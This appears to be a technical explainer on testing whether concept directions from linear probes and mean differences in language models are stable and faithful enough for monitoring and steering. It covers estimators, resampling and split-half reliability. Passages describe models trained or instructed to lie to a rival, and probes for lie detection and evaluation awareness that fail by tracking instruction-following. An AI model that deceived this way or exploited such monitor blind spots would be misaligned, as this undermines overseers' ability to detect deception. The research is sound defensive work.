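# Testing whether a probe-derived concept direction is reliable enough for steering or monitoring

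## Concept directions and three ways they can be unreliable

A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept inside a language model. The concept can be anything people can label in text, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment, or awareness of being tested. The main uses of these vectors are monitoring and steering. Monitoring means scoring the model's internal state along the direction and flagging inputs or outputs whose score crosses a threshold. Steering means pushing the internal state along the direction while the model runs, to change what it writes. Both uses assume that the vector represents the concept and that repeating the work with different texts would produce roughly the same vector. Either assumption may be false even if the direction correctly sorts a set of labelled texts.

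### From labelled texts to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state as the token's input embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that recurs in this literature, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. To turn a whole text into one vector, researchers choose a layer and a token, often the last, and keep that token's hidden state h at that layer. Sadeghi and Becker did this with answers to factual questions, labelled true or false, and with Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative.

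The simplest direction to compute from such vectors is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, subtracts the average for contexts that look like real deployment from the average for contexts that look like tests, and rescales the result to a standard length.

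A linear probe is a classifier that computes a single score from the hidden state:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, one per entry of h. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the offset b sets where the score crosses zero. A positive score counts as "concept present". The usual training method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability and fits w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. Rescaled to length one, w is also a concept direction, but it may differ from the mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the mean difference depends only on the two class averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training example and can find a direction that separates the classes better. A later section compares these and other estimators.

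### A worked example

Suppose that hidden states had only two entries, and that someone had collected six statements, three true and three false.

| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| True | (5, 2) | 5 | 3 |
| True | (7, 4) | 7 | 3 |
| False | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| False | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |

The true statements average (5, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so the mean difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. A common measure of how well a direction separates the classes is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one text at random from each class, the AUROC is the chance that the text with the concept gets the higher score. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. The table contains nine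 pairs of a true and a false statement. Along (1, 0), the true statement scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 3 and the false statement scores 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1.5 does better, giving every true statement +1.5 and every false one −1.5, for an AUROC of 1. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it doesn't help separate them on its own. But within each class it rises and falls with the first entry, so subtracting it cancels their shared variation.

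Researchers compare the two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. The cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (1, −1) is 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. Both vectors come from the same six statements, and either could arguably be called "the truth direction".

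For monitoring, a developer only reads the score. For steering, the developer replaces h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. For the false statement at (2, 2), adding 3 × (1, 0) gives (5, 2), the average of the true statements. Moving it along (1, −1) instead, until the probe gives the same score as for a true statement, gives (3.5, 0.5). This lowers the second entry, even though true and false statements do not differ in that entry on average. Whether the later layers respond to that state as they would to a true statement depends on the model and cannot be determined from the six scores.

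### Why high accuracy does not fix the direction

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and labelled examples are often scarce. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Examples are also scarce for image classifiers, where the same kind of vector is called a concept activation vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report an average of 50 examples per concept in one widely used dataset.

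If a probe is trained on 100 texts whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the 100 vectors span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. At least 3,996 independent directions are therefore perpendicular to all of them, and adding any of these to w leaves every training score unchanged. The training data do not distinguish between the resulting probes. Unless the vectors are linearly dependent, some hyperplane (the flat boundary on which the probe's score is zero) also separates the 100 points under any labelling, so a probe can reach perfect training accuracy even when the labels are assigned by coin toss.

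In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six datasets at each of 28 layers and found that a linear classifier could separate 152 of the 168 training sets without error. One of the datasets, HateXplain, was separable at 26 of the 28 layers, yet no method in their comparison classified more than 79% of its held-out texts correctly, even at the best layer of the largest model. Plain logistic regression also has no finite solution on separable data, because doubling the length of any w that separates the data always improves the fit. A penalty on the length of w fixes this by selecting one of the many separating hyperplanes, but the one it selects depends on which texts were in the sample.

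Accuracy on held-out texts is better evidence, but it does not identify a unique direction either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses three standard estimators to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The estimators produced geometrically distinct directions, and at their best layers they reached balanced accuracies (the average accuracy across the two classes) of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92.

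A direction with a good score can therefore let its user down in at least three ways, which have different causes and different remedies.

### The direction changes when the data are redrawn

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures how much a probe's direction changes with its training questions, using 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The experiment fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fold of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar of the five weight vectors. Their median cosine similarity was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 35 and 33 degrees. The corresponding figure for the mean difference, computed from the same data, was 0.99. With five equal folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their questions, so probes trained on entirely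 separate samples would probably agree less.

The difference between the two class means had a stable direction while the probe's fitted weights changed, so the instability came from fitting the probe. A developer who had looked only at the probe might have concluded that the model had no consistent direction for the concept.

An unstable direction can also change a conclusion. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score for whether a concept pushes an image classifier toward a given class, where 0.5 means no consistent influence. They warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next because the random reference images differ. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of reference examples. Adding reference examples therefore makes the vector more stable, but the proof treats the concept examples as fixed, so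 it does not cover the variation that comes from having only 50 of them.

### The direction is reproducible but tracks something else

A probe may rely on a spurious correlate, which *Probing the Probes* (2025) defines as a feature that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. In the paper's experiments, concept vectors from linear classifiers often had high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

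In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. In conversations with a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer.

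Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, and then applied a "truth" probe fitted on ally conversations. The probe's mean AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006 over three training runs. Its ranking was almost completely reversed in each run, so repeating the experiment would have given the same wrong result. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. That probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain, but its score shows that the true bit could still be recovered from the hidden states.

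The usual validation does not detect this. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, instead of using reward training, and compared a probe fitted on one wording of the prompt with a probe carried over from another wording. Both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

A larger sample of the same kind of text is also unlikely to help. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested published probes on questions where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For instance, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies either "(13)" or "[11]". One of the probes was built from a dataset of 129,776 responses. In Llama 3.3 70B, it separated true answers from the falsehoods of role-played characters,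 such as a flat-earther, with an AUROC of 0.901, but it scored only 0.032 on the formatting questions. With that many examples, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the failure. The probe seems to have largely tracked compliance with instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on data that included cases where obedience required a false answer, it scored 1.000 on the formatting questions and 0.976 on the role-play. The formatting score is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data to remove that confusion, but the role-play score suggests that the correction carries over beyond the formatting questions.

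### The direction tracks the concept but does not change behaviour as intended

Sadeghi and Becker computed a series of directions running from a near-optimal classifier to the mean difference, and tested each one for monitoring and steering. They compared steering effects at an equal side effect, meaning an equal change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more. Across three models and two concepts, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But when steering toward truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true over false answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so the mismatch between monitoring and steering doesn't always occur, but it is a risk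 to check for in each case.

In Jayabahu's game, a direction ranked the true bit perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma model, but adding it to the hidden state made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as the median hidden state. One possible reason is that the prompt states the bit outright, and the direction may track a leftover copy of it that the model doesn't use to choose its answer.

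Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which features picked up by a truth probe affect the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal-sized set that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Theory also gives a reason to expect some mismatch of this kind. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, even if a model represents concepts as directions, the vector that represents a concept and the vector that best reads it out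 can differ.

### Why one test cannot stand in for another

Each of these failures needs its own test. Refitting the probe on fresh samples shows whether the direction is stable, and a later section covers the resampling methods. Testing what the direction tracks requires texts in which the concept is present without its likely correlates, or the reverse. Testing how the direction affects the model's behaviour requires steering with it and measuring that behaviour by some means other than the probe.

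Gao and colleagues set the strength of each push, α, by solving for the value that brings the probe's own probability to an extreme. Steering succeeded in 100% of cases by that criterion, because choosing α this way guarantees it. But in one of their printed examples, a push toward hateful speech produced a sentence praising diverse perspectives and an inclusive society. They recognise the limitation, and had a separate language model judge steered outputs for sentiment.

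Successful steering does not show that a direction is the only candidate. For sentiment in a Llama model, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the mean difference with a vector from another standard method. The two vectors pointed in substantially opposed directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the measured sentiment of their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath treat as negligible. The gap could also be small because neither vector had much effect, so the comparison needs an unsteered baseline.

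## Estimating the direction so that it can be reproduced

Two researchers with the same labelled texts can get different directions if they use different estimators. The common estimators differ mainly in how they treat variation within each class, such as differences in length or subject among true statements. Using that variation can make a direction classify better, but it can also make the direction depend more on the particular texts in the sample.

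### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

With μ₁ and μ₀ for the average hidden states of the texts with and without the concept, the mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This estimator does not account for how widely the hidden states spread within each class. Of all unit vectors, the one in the estimated direction puts the average scores of the two classes furthest apart. With n independent texts per class, the estimate is typically off by about √(2e/n) along an axis where the within-class variance is e.

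A wide gap between the averages is of limited use to a classifier if the scores within each class also spread widely. The Fisher discriminant corrects for the spread:

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix of the hidden state, averaged over the two classes. Multiplying Δμ by Σ_W⁻¹ shrinks the components along which texts of the same class vary a lot and enlarges those along which they vary little. The resulting direction maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the score. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

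*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Within each class, the first channel has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice as much weight as the first, even though its average is the same in both classes.

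The second channel gets this weight because the two channels tend to move in opposite directions within a class, so adding twice the second to the first cancels much of the noise. The gap between the class averages stays at 3, but the within-class variance of the score falls from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the correlation between the score and the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

### Why a good classifier's weights can point away from the concept

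Haufe and colleagues wrote for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then use the weights to locate the source of a signal. If one electrode picks up the signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, the best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the two weights are equally large. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

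They therefore distinguish a filter (the weights that extract a signal) from a pattern (the direction in which the signal appears in the data). A large filter weight on one entry of a hidden state may mean that the entry carries the concept or that it carries noise that contaminates other, more informative entries, and the weights alone do not show which.

Haufe and colleagues convert the filter to the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σ_h. For a single score, this amounts to computing the covariance of each entry with the score. They prove that only this pattern leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score.

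Applied to the Fisher discriminant, the operation returns the mean difference. The total covariance is the within-class part plus a part due to the gap between the classes:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

where π is the share of texts with the concept. Multiplying the first term by Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives Δμ. Multiplying the second gives Δμ again, times a number. Together,

Σ_h Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

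In the two-channel example, this turns (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0). The discriminant and the mean difference thus represent the same class structure, with the discriminant suited to reading the concept and the mean difference to describing how the classes differ.

In language models, the probe weights and the pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took hidden states from a model's written reasoning, inserted each one into a run in which the model answered directly, and trained probes to predict which insertions would lead to the correct answer. Across the 150 probes, the pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The median similarity between the probe weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, equivalent to angles of about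 73 and 77 degrees.

Converting weights into a pattern doesn't repair a bad probe, however. If the labels confuse truthfulness with obedience, the pattern will describe the mixture.

### A family of directions between the two

The Fisher discriminant is rarely available in its pure form. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix I before inverting:

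w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

This defines a family of directions with a single setting, λ. Along an axis where the within-class variance is e, the formula divides Δμ by e + λ. When λ is much larger than every e, the divisor is nearly the same on all axes, so the result points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. As λ falls, differences in variance between axes affect the direction more. The table shows this for the two-channel example, where τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, is 0.585. Each direction is scaled to have a first entry of 1, which keeps the gap between the class averages at 3.

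| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | Within-class variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 0.42 |
| τ | (1, 0.41) | 22° | 0.80 |
| 10τ | (1, 0.05) | 3° | 0.99 |
| No upper limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.02 |

A small λ would make the direction less reproducible even if Σ_W were known exactly. Without λ, dividing the sampling error √(2e/n) by e gives √(2/(en)), which grows without bound as e approaches zero. Axes along which the texts barely vary can then contribute most of the noise in the direction. With a positive λ, the error on any axis is at most 1/√(2λn).

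Sadeghi and Becker show that when Σ_W has no inverse, the direction approaches the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the sample as λ goes to zero. This limit is not the Fisher discriminant. All the training texts in a class then get exactly the same score. This happened in the six-statement example in the previous section, where every true statement scored 3 along (1, −1) and every false one scored 0. In thousands of dimensions, a perfect result like this mostly reflects which deviations happened to be missing from the sample, and a new sample will be missing different ones.

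The raw value of λ means little because hidden states differ in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker found a τ of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so they report λ as a multiple of τ. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and an isotropic one with the same total variance get equal weight. Classification worked best at τ or 3τ in all six of their model-concept combinations. Steering worked best with a direction closer to the mean difference, as a later section discusses.

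### Why logistic regression needs a penalty

Logistic regression doesn't estimate Σ_W at all. It searches for the weights that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b)))

over the training texts, where y is +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for the others. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, the result points the same way as the Fisher discriminant, so logistic regression also cancels within-class noise.

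This minimum does not exist on separable data, as noted in the previous section. The probe in the six-statement example has scores of ±1.5 and a loss of 0.201 per statement. Doubling w and b lowers the loss to 0.049, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.002. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) also shows that a finite solution exists whenever no hyperplane separates the two classes.

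Unpenalised logistic regression may have no finite solution even when there are more texts than dimensions. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE* describes a sharp threshold when both numbers are large. Whether a separating hyperplane exists depends on the ratio of dimensions to texts and the strength of the signal, not on the details of the covariance. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) likewise finds that a strong signal and a high dimension can together make separation likely, even with far more examples than dimensions. Unpenalised regression is therefore more likely to have no finite solution when the model represents the concept clearly.

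Software still returns a vector in such cases because the solver stops at some tolerance or iteration limit, and the vector depends partly on those settings. A ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, removes this dependence. This λ acts similarly to the one in w_λ, but their values are not interchangeable.

The strength of the penalty also affects the direction of w. On separable data with fewer texts than dimensions, as the penalty approaches zero, the probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest texts of both classes. Only those texts determine the direction, so replacing a few of them can change it. As the penalty grows very strong, the probe instead approaches the mean difference in the coordinates it was trained in. Researchers often rescale each entry of the hidden state to unit variance before training and convert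 the weights back afterwards. The strong-penalty limit is then the mean difference with each entry divided by its variance, which can differ considerably from Δμ. Reporting the penalty without the scaling therefore doesn't fully specify the estimator.

### How the penalty sets signal against noise

RAPTOR, from Gao and colleagues, is a ridge logistic probe with a tuned penalty. It rescales the hidden states using only the training texts, tries 100 penalties, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on separate validation texts. It then refits the probe on both sets, converts the weights back to the original scale, and normalises the weight vector to length one.

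To explain the effect of the penalty, Gao and colleagues analyse an idealised case. Each hidden state has p independent Gaussian entries of equal variance. A true direction v determines how probable each label is. They fit a ridge probe to n examples and let n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. The fitted weights have two parts: a signal part of length α along v, and a noise part of length σ perpendicular to it. In the limit, α and σ settle at fixed values that depend on n/p, the strength of the signal and λ. The cosine similarity between the probe and the true direction is then

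α/√(α² + σ²)

Now suppose that a second researcher trains the same kind of probe on an independent sample. Both probes have the same signal part. Their noise parts point in unrelated directions, and in a high-dimensional space two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of the two probes is therefore about α², and each has length √(α² + σ²), so their cosine similarity is about

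α²/(α² + σ²)

Gao and colleagues present this as an approximation. In this setting, the agreement between two independent probes is the square of either probe's similarity to the true direction v. If the probes agree at 0.81, each has a similarity of 0.90 to v, and if they agree at 0.50, each has a similarity of 0.71. The conversion doesn't hold for a biased dataset, where both probes may share an error that doesn't lower their agreement.

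In the idealised case, test accuracy also depends on the fitted probe only through α/σ and rises with it, so the penalty that gives the best accuracy should also give the best agreement. This may not hold for real hidden states, because their entries are correlated. The idealised case has no correlated noise to cancel, so the mean difference and the discriminant would point the same way given unlimited data. With correlated entries, the two directions differ, and the more accurate one may be less stable.

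Gao and colleagues also checked their theory on real hidden states. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they varied the number of training texts and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median correlation was 0.90, but they reported each combination at the penalty that gave the best rank correlation. They did not test the formula for agreement between probes in this check.

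### Accuracy and stability on real hidden states

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and six datasets, with five random splits of each dataset. They compared RAPTOR with the mean difference and with a logistic probe whose penalty was fixed at one over the number of training texts. RAPTOR tunes this penalty within a range from a hundredth of that value to 10,000 times it. They also compared RAPTOR with the Gaussian Concept Subspace, a method from *Beyond Single Concept Vector* that replaces a single probe vector with a distribution of vectors.

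To measure stability, they used three of the models and all six datasets, giving 18 settings. In each of 20 runs, they dropped a random 20% of the training and validation texts and re-estimated the direction. They then averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the directions over all pairs of runs and all layers. Any two runs shared most of their texts, which raises the similarity, as the next section explains.

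| Estimator | Accuracy, best layer | Accuracy, average over layers | Median stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 86.6% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 84.9% | 78.5% | 0.95 |

Tuning the penalty improved both accuracy and stability, as the theory would suggest. RAPTOR was more stable than the fixed penalty in 15 of the 18 settings, even though it retuned its penalty in every run. The fixed penalty was probably too weak for many of these datasets. On CommonClaim, one of the harder datasets, it had lower best-layer accuracy than the mean difference in all six models and was less stable in all three models tested for stability.

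Choosing between RAPTOR and the mean difference involves a trade-off. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the threshold, since Gao and colleagues placed the mean-difference boundary halfway between the class averages and did not tune it. But Sadeghi and Becker's best probes also clearly beat the mean difference on AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

The score at the most stable layer is less informative, because its median across settings rounded to 1.00 for RAPTOR, the Gaussian Concept Subspace and the mean difference. The probe may not classify well at that layer, so a developer should check stability at the layer they will use.

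A probe can be less stable than the mean difference even with more data and a tuned penalty. In the chain-of-thought study, the probes' weights varied across folds far more than the mean difference did, although the study chose each ridge penalty by cross-validation. A typical Llama probe also had roughly 12,000 training states, about three times the number of dimensions, though many came from the same piece of reasoning and so were not independent. Yet the probes' performance hardly changed across folds, with a median standard deviation in AUROC of 0.011. Similar scores across folds are therefore weak evidence of similar weights.

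The pattern computed from each probe was as stable as the mean difference. A developer who has already trained a probe can therefore get a more stable direction by multiplying the probe's weights by the data covariance, which requires no matrix inverse.

However, the mean difference can be highly stable even when part of it does not represent the concept. Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference in Gemma contained a large component that helped with neither classification nor steering. Such a component can be the same in every sample, which raises the cosine similarity.

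### When principal components lose the concept

Some steering methods begin with pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. For each pair, the difference is

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

The average of these differences, d̄, is the mean difference. Instead of using it directly, a developer may run principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The first principal component is the unit vector u that maximises the sum of

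(u·(dᵢ − d̄))²

over all pairs. The subtraction of d̄, called centring, is a standard part of the method. Here it removes the mean difference before the search begins. What remains is the variation from one pair to another, which may or may not have anything to do with the concept.

The six statements from the previous section show that this can fail completely. If each true statement is paired with the false one in the same position, every difference is (3, 0). Centring turns all three differences into (0, 0), which leaves no principal component to find, even though all three pairs give the same direction.

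Now suppose the developer keeps one true statement, (5, 2), and compares it with each of the three false ones. The differences are (5, 2), (3, 0) and (1, −2), and their average is (3, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (2, 2), (0, 0) and (−2, −2), so the first component points along (1, 1). The false statements differ from each other along this direction, which is perpendicular to (1, −1), the direction that separates true from false perfectly.

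The same thing happens whenever the positive prompt is constant, because hᵢ⁺ then cancels out of dᵢ − d̄, leaving only the deviations of the negative prompts from their average. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad reports this problem in repeng, a software library for making steering vectors. The positive prompt was a fixed request to talk about a concept such as oceans, and the negative prompts went through a list of other words. At every layer, the library's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone. The library's directions from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for mean-difference directions.

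The low agreement was a warning sign here, but the same problem might occur without it. If the negative prompts varied mainly in one respect, such as length, their first component could be highly reproducible and still be unrelated to the concept. The report by bamdad concerns only constant positive prompts. When both prompts vary, the first component can recover the concept if the concept's strength differs a lot between pairs. Skipping the centring step keeps the mean difference in the calculation. In the example with one fixed true statement, the first component is then (1, 0.27), about 15 degrees from the mean difference, but using the mean difference itself is simpler.

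The same library had a second problem, which more data would not fix. For hidden states with more than 500 entries, it computed the principal component with a randomised algorithm and did not set the random seed, so the same inputs could produce a different vector on each run. For strong concepts the change was too small to notice, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Switching to the exact algorithm removes this variation. Before measuring how much a direction depends on its texts, a developer should run the estimator twice on identical inputs and confirm that the two vectors match.

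## Measuring reproducibility with split halves, subsamples and the bootstrap

If two runs on identical inputs give the same vector, any change in the direction comes from the choice of texts. The ideal test is to collect a second set of texts of the same size from the same source, estimate the direction again and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The expected value of this similarity is called the independent-sample agreement. Collecting a second dataset is expensive, so developers usually resample the texts they already have. Resampling procedures differ in how much data the compared samples share, and the same direction can score 0.33 under one procedure and 0.89 under another.

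### The procedures

Split halves compare two estimates that have no text in common:

1. Divide the texts at random into two halves, keeping closely related texts in the same half.
2. Run the whole estimation on each half, including any rescaling and tuning.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two directions.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and average the results.

Subsampling leaves out part of the data at random:

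1. Draw a fraction f of the texts, taking each text at most once.
2. Estimate the direction from the texts drawn.
3. Repeat many times and average the cosine similarity over pairs of runs.

The bootstrap keeps the size of the dataset but allows repeats:

1. From n texts, draw n with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the direction from this resample.
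3. Compare it with the direction from the full data, or with the direction from another resample.
4. Repeat many times and average.

*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) describes a tradeoff between the bootstrap and subsampling. A bootstrap dataset is as large as the original, but its duplicated examples distort the distribution. Subsampling avoids that distortion but leaves fewer examples.

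### What each procedure reports for a mean difference

The mean difference is simple enough to work out the expected score exactly. Let s be the true mean difference, which an unlimited supply of texts would give, and let d be the estimate from n texts per class:

d = s + e

The error e has an expected squared length of T/n, where T is the total variance within the two classes, summed over all dimensions. (For paired prompts, T is the total variance of the pair differences and n the number of pairs.) One number then describes how noisy the estimate is:

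r = T/(n|s|²)

The ratio r is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the data is |s|²/T, so r = 1/(n × SNR).

If the error spreads over many dimensions, its length hardly varies between samples. Like the noise part of the idealised probe in the previous section, the error is also nearly perpendicular to the signal and to the error of any independent sample. The vector d then has a squared length of about |s|²(1 + r) and a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + r) with the true direction.

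With split halves, each estimate uses n/2 texts per class, so its squared error doubles to 2T/n. The errors of the two halves are independent and contribute almost nothing to the dot product, which is about |s|². Each vector's squared length is |s|²(1 + 2r), so the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 2r).

A bootstrap resample scatters around the full-data estimate about as widely as that estimate scatters around the truth. If the full-data direction is d, the resample's direction is d + e*, where e* is a second error about as long as e. Both directions contain the first error, e, so it counts as agreement. Their dot product is |d|², or |s|²(1 + r), and the resample's squared length is |s|²(1 + 2r), so their cosine is √((1 + r)/(1 + 2r)). Two resamples also share d, and their cosine is (1 + r)/(1 + 2r).

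Two subsamples that each contain a fraction f of the texts share about f²n texts per class. The shared texts add T/n to the dot product of the two subsample vectors, bringing it to |s|²(1 + r). Each vector has a squared length of |s|²(1 + r/f).

| Comparison | Expected cosine | No signal | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and true direction | 1/√(1 + r) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Two separate samples of full size | 1/(1 + r) | 0 | 0.50 |
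| Two disjoint halves | 1/(1 + 2r) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Two bootstraps | (1 + r)/(1 + 2r) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Bootstrap and full data | √((1 + r)/(1 + 2r)) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Two subsamples of fraction f | (1 + r)/(1 + r/f) | f | 0.89 for f = 0.8 |

The "no signal" column gives the noise floor, which is the score when the two classes do not differ and r is infinite. This floor is 0.71 for a bootstrap compared with the full data. The floor is this high because the full-data direction is pure noise, and resampling adds a noise vector of the same length at a right angle to it, which turns the direction by 45 degrees.

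When r is 1, signal and error are equally long, and a second dataset would give a direction at 60 degrees to the first, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. A developer who instead compared directions computed after dropping 20% of the texts at a time would report a cosine similarity of 0.89.

For two subsets of equal size, the floor is the fraction of each subset's examples that also appear in the other. Gao and colleagues kept 80% of the texts in each run, so a mean-like estimator would score about 0.80 on noise alone. The floor for the five-fold comparison in the chain-of-thought study would be 0.75. If a developer instead compares a subset of m examples with the full set of N, the floor is √(m/N). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses a reference vector computed from 500 examples, so subsets of 100 drawn from those examples would score 0.45 without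 any signal.

### From the split-half score to the true direction

The split-half score has a floor of zero, but it understates the quality of the final direction because each half has only half the data. A formula that psychologists have used since 1910 corrects for this. Charles Spearman and William Brown each derived it to estimate the reliability of a full test from the correlation between its halves. With c as the average split-half cosine, the Spearman–Brown correction is

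2c/(1 + c)

Substituting c = 1/(1 + 2r) gives 1/(1 + r), the agreement between estimates from two independent full-size samples. As in the previous section, the square root of this agreement is the cosine between the full-data estimate and the true direction. In the worked case, c is 0.33, the corrected value is 0.50 and the square root is 0.71, consistent with the table.

Neuroscientists use the same two steps to find the highest correlation that any model could reach with noisy brain recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, compare this method with one that needs no resampling. The alternative measures the variance of the averaged recording, subtracts the part due to noise, and divides by the original variance. For a mean difference, the equivalent is

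(|d|² − T̂/n)/|d|²

where T̂ is the total variance measured in the sample. This also estimates 1/(1 + r). A developer who uses the mean difference can therefore compute the agreement from one pass over the data and use split halves as a check. A large gap between the two would suggest that the texts are not independent.

The square root of the split-half score can be much higher than the score itself. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked survey questions by how strongly ideology divided the answers. The rankings from two random halves of the respondents correlated at only 0.35, which has a square root of about 0.59. A language model's predicted ranking correlated with a half at 0.47. The model can match one half better than the other half can because its prediction has no sampling noise, while the rankings from both halves do.

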